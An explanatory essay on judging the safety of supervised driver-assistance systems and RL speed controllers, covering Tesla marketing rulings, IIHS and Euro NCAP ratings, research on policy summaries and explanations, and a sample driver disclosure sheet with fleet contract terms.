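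By the rule of three, driving 12,000 miles in a year without a crash is evidence only that the car probably crashes less than once every 4,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one reported crash every 526,000 miles. Even if a car crashed ten times as often, about four in five owners would have a year without a crash, so their recommendations are weak evidence that it is safe.

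A supervised system looks even better, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that would have counted against it. An owner who brakes in time at a junction may soon forget doing so, unless the car records the intervention.

People who watch two policies only briefly can prefer the worse one. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) showed people clips of programs playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked which program they would choose to play on their behalf. Clips of only the opening moments were most misleading for the two programs that differed most in skill. The better program seemed to take more risks at the start, which put people off.

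### Drivers who trust too much

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed regular users of three driver-assistance systems that all require the driver to watch the road. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Users also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

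The Jerusalem Post's *Many US drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving* reports a sample of 600 active users. If the Cadillac, Tesla and Nissan groups were of similar size, the difference between Cadillac and Tesla could be from 1 to 21 percentage points, but Nissan's figure is clearly lower. The design of the systems may explain part of this, since Cadillac's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Different systems may also attract different buyers. The survey measured what people said they were comfortable with, not how often they crashed.

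A system's name can also make it sound more capable than it is. In an earlier survey, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five systems, telling them only the names. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that "Autopilot" was the name that most suggested drivers could turn their attention elsewhere.

### Rulings on names and advertising

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026),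 the department reduced this penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot". Tesla avoided the suspension because it had stopped using the name in its Californian marketing by 17 February 2026. It had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving".

Tesla nevertheless sued to reverse the decision. It argues that nobody could buy or use these features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they do not make the car autonomous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Such statements matter, but the IIHS survey suggests they are not enough, since roughly two in five Autopilot users were comfortable treating the car as self-driving despite the warnings.

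In December 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Tesla's investors. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the judges took Elon Musk to have claimed that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it, not that the technology drives more safely than a human. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that car owners have asked the full Ninth Circuit to let them sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains offences for marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

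These rules come too late for many buyers. The advertising in the Californian case began in May 2021, more than four years before the ruling. A ban on a misleading name also gives buyers no information about how well the system works.

### Ratings, crash reports and recalls

Euro NCAP, the European programme best known for crash-testing new cars, also grades motorway assistance. One part of its *Assisted Driving gradings* covers how well the system helps without encouraging drivers to rely on it too much, and the other covers how it protects people when something goes wrong. The protocol covers driver monitoring, steering, speed control, system failures and the information manufacturers give consumers. Business Motoring's *Euro NCAP scores Kia, Toyota high on assisted driving* lists the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X among the cars rated "Very Good", and reports that Tesla's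 results disappointed.

In 2026, Euro NCAP changed its main safety rating to put more emphasis on driver monitoring. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes that testers will also check speed-limit information on real roads. This check is useful for judging a learned speed controller, because even a good policy will drive too fast if the limit it receives is too high.

IIHS separately rates safeguards, such as detecting when the driver has looked away. In the first round, published in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor and only one acceptable. The rating does not cover how well the system drives.

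| Public source | What a user can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP grade | Whether the assistance works in standard tests and keeps the driver involved | Rare failures, and changes in later software |
| IIHS safeguard rating | Whether the system guards against inattention and misuse | How well it steers and brakes |
| Company safety report | Crashes per mile, as the company counts them | Often a fair comparison, and results for each software version |
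| Official crash database | What happened in individual reported crashes | Usually the miles driven, so there is no crash rate |
| Recall notice | A fault that somebody found, and the planned remedy | Undiscovered faults, and proof that the remedy works |

Company reports can mislead even when every number is accurate. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 4 in towns, and drive half their miles on each, so their average is 2.5. If people use an assistance system only on motorways and it makes no difference to safety, it will still have 60% fewer crashes per mile than that average. Readers should check that the comparison covers the same kinds of road.

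A careful company can look worse in official databases. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of more crashes, and so report more, than one that waits for customers to call. A low number of recalls is also hard to interpret, because it may mean either that the car has few faults or that nobody has looked for them.

### Choosing what people see

Researchers have tried to give people something more informative than a test drive. Amir and Amir's method selects clips of situations in which the choice of action matters most. It uses the policy's Q-values (its estimates of future reward):

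importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value.

For example, if a car is approaching a stopped lorry, braking might have a value of 50 and accelerating −50, so the importance, which is the difference between them, is 100. On an empty road, the values might be 80 and 78, so the importance is only 2.

The method picked five clips from 50 simulated games. In the first experiment, 40 people compared programs that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. They were more likely to choose the better program after seeing the selected clips than after seeing random ones, with an odds ratio of 2.4, which would raise a 60% share of correct choices, for example, to 78%. But the difference was significant for only one of the three pairs of programs. In a second experiment with 48 people, the selected clips did better than random ones for all three pairs. A version that avoided showing similar clips helped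 further, but only with the hardest pair.

People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the first experiment, the selected clips helped most with the medium-difficulty pair, yet people felt no more confident than with random clips. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers do not realise what a short summary leaves out.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea with simulated motorway driving. They trained one steering policy for 10,000 rounds and another for 3,000. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps respectively, but the less trained one failed in some simple situations that the other handled. Sixty people saw either ten critical situations for each policy, a one-minute drive, or ten random situations. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in several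 new situations.

People who saw critical situations were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups made no such distinction. Answers about trust did not differ significantly between the policies. People who saw critical situations were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, so the method increased reliance on the worse policy too.

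A more serious weakness is that the policy's own estimates determine which situations count as critical. If a policy has not learned that red lights matter, the summary will not include any, and the user has to notice that they are missing. Huang and colleagues tested this with 72 people, using the video game Pong. Seeing the policy make a wrong move clearly reduced trust, but leaving out an important situation did not reduce it significantly. Almost half of the people who saw only correct moves would still have taken control in situations like those they had just seen the policy handle.

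*I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that summaries of two policies can look alike even if one is far better overall, because both may act well in the few situations shown. A manufacturer could also show only its best clips. An independent assessor should therefore choose the situations from the hazard analysis and include the failures.

### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation can also give people a wrong idea of what a policy will do. *xSRL* (2024) describes a test in which 270 people judged simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Some saw numerical estimates of reward and risk at particular moments, some a diagram of the robot's overall strategy, and some both. They answered questions about what the robot would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

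| What people saw | Correct answers, unsafe robots | Correct answers, safe robots |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates at particular moments | 48% | 69% |
| Diagram of the strategy | 60% | 74% |
| Both | 60% | 77% |

People did worse with the unsafe robots, where a correct judgement matters most, and adding the estimates to the diagram did not help with those robots. All the groups received some explanation, so the results do not show how well people would have done without one. The explanations were also often inaccurate. The diagram's predictions matched 63% of the robot's actions under normal conditions, but only 32% to 34% after developers had added safety measures or trained the robot with them, so even a user who understood the diagram perfectly would be wrong about most of the safer robots' actions.

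More recent experiments use other tasks and methods, so they do not replicate these results. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered on average 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with a new kind of summary of how several policies work together, and 3.1 with an older kind. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) warns that users may assume an updated policy is better than the old one, and shows that demonstrations can help them compare the two. The same assumption would be risky for a car owner whose speed controller changes overnight. *D'BEAST* (2026) links a simulated car's choice of action to particular bad experiences in its training log, and examines how the choice changes when one of them is left out. This could help an assessor who has the log, which a passenger does not.

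A vehicle could also display an estimate of how well it will handle the next task. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot past craters to a goal. They could steer it themselves, let it drive, or abandon the mission. Before some missions, the robot ran 100 simulations and displayed its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good".

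Significantly fewer missions ended in a crater with these messages than with none, partly because people abandoned more missions. Trust rose slightly, but the increase was not significant. Other participants received random messages, but the published test of mission outcomes excludes them, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the accuracy of the messages.

The published formula for the messages has a fault that no user could have noticed. It divides expected gains by expected losses, which are negative, so the final score can never fall below zero. Under the printed formula, a robot that failed in every simulation would display "fair" confidence, and one with equal expected gains and losses would display "good". This may be a printing error, but it shows why someone has to compare such messages with what happens. If a car displays "good" before 1,000 trips, the assessor should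 count how many went well.

Brett Israelsen and Nisar Ahmed helped to develop the underlying method. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises an earlier experiment in which supervisors of a simulated delivery robot completed more deliveries when they received two kinds of confidence report. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a later version of the method, in which the robot reassesses its chances of success during the task if its observations no longer match its predictions. This would suit a car that drives into unexpected fog. But the reassessment relies on a model of the world, so if a car's model overestimates its grip on ice, the car's estimate of its chances of stopping would also be too high.

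### A one-page disclosure

A driver needs less information than an assessor, but it has to be specific. The following example is for an invented speed controller trained by RL:

| Item | Text for the driver |
|---|---|
| Function | Sets your speed and following distance. You steer and must watch the road. |
| Operating domain | Motorways, 60 to 120 km/h, dry or wet. Do not use it in snow, ice, fog or roadworks. It cannot detect ice. |
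| Tested failure rate | In 120,000 km with this version, our test drivers had to brake twice to prevent a collision. The true rate could be as high as once in 19,000 km (95% confidence). |
| Known weaknesses | It may brake too late if the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle. This happened in 4 of 50 track tests. |
| Fallback | A separate emergency brake with its own radar. It may not prevent a collision if you are closing at more than 80 km/h. |
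| Software | Version 4.2, retrained in March 2026. Results from earlier versions are not included. |
| Independent check | Name of the assessor, date, and a link to the test report |
| Reporting a fault | Press the button on the wheel to save the last 60 seconds, then contact us or the vehicle authority. |

Someone who drives 15,000 km a year on motorways might have to prevent a collision about once every 15 months, if the true rate is as high as the limit on the sheet. This is hard, because drivers can get used to not paying attention over more than a year of faultless driving. The sheet should also state the figure in months, since "once in 19,000 km" sounds rare.

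Knowing a system's weaknesses is probably more useful to a driver than knowing its failure rate. Huang and colleagues point out that a passenger who knows only that a car has driven a million miles without an accident cannot tell which situations are still beyond it. A driver who knows that the system has trouble with stopped vehicles can leave a longer gap or switch it off in heavy traffic.

The sheet leaves out the reward function because a driver could do little with it. It also includes no claim about deaths, since 120,000 km is far too short a distance to support one. The manufacturer has to replace the sheet after each update that changes the controller, and the assessor has to confirm the numbers, or readers will have no more reason to trust it than an advertisement.

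### What fleet buyers should put in the contract

A fleet buyer can ask for everything on the sheet and also for the evidence behind it. The contract should require:

- the full safety case and the independent assessor's report, including unresolved doubts;
- raw test counts for the version the buyer will receive, and the number of candidate policies the developer rejected;
- access to the reward function for an assessor bound by confidentiality;
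- permission to test the vehicles on the buyer's own routes, and to test the safety filter with deliberately bad commands;
- notice of every update, with new test results and the right to refuse it or return to the previous version;
- direct access to recordings of collisions and driver interventions;
- prompt warning of faults found in any other customer's vehicles;
- the right to stop using the function at the supplier's expense if the failure rate exceeds an agreed limit.

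The right to refuse updates needs an exception for urgent safety repairs, or a buyer could keep a dangerous version on the road to avoid a day of disruption.

A large buyer can also check the supplier's figures. Suppose it orders 200 vans with the speed controller in the example, and each will drive 40,000 km a year on motorways. It could start with 20 vans for two months, which would cover about 133,000 km, slightly more than the manufacturer's test. If the failure rate were at the limit on the sheet, the buyer would expect about 7 dangerous situations, and the chance of 13 or more would be below 5%. A count of 13 would therefore be good reason to stop the rollout and question the figures on the sheet. The vans should record hard braking automatically, because drivers may not report every incident.

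Small firms rarely have the bargaining power for such a contract, but they could buy jointly or copy the terms a large city has negotiated. The employees who will drive the vans also have a stake in the purchase. A delivery firm usually has no equivalent of the military's user representative, but it could let the drivers see the evidence and try the vehicles before it signs.

### Should users have to judge the risk at all?

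There is a good argument that drivers, passengers and fleet buyers shouldn't have to judge the safety of these subsystems themselves. Airline passengers rely on an authority that has the expertise to assess flight-control software and can ground the aircraft. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method places a heavy mental burden on users. In the xSRL test, people given the best explanations still got about 40% of the answers about unsafe robots wrong. A manufacturer could also use detailed disclosures to blame the driver, on the grounds that the driver had received them.

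Users need safety information partly because authorities in some countries, such as the United States, don't check a system before it goes on sale. Users may also notice faults that official tests miss, and buyers who can compare products give manufacturers a reason to improve them. Some people would accept a higher risk in return for mobility, for example because they can no longer drive, but they can only make that choice if they know the risk.

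Much of this disagreement disappears once the user's role is clear. A person supervising a speed controller needs to know when it fails, because they have to take over. No authority can decide for them whether to brake when the lorry ahead has stopped. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no controls, so knowing that the car handles roundabouts badly is of little use once the journey has begun. The authority should therefore decide on the passenger's behalf whether the risk is acceptable, and publish its reasons.

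Even for supervised systems, the authority, not the driver, should decide whether the overall failure rate is acceptable. Few people can judge a failure rate of once in 19,000 km, and a driver who accepts it also exposes everyone else on the road to the risk. But drivers can learn two or three specific weaknesses, and the authority can require the manufacturer to test whether they have learned them. If most drivers tested still expect the car to stop for a stationary lorry, the manufacturer has to fix the car or restrict the function, because a longer warning is unlikely to help.
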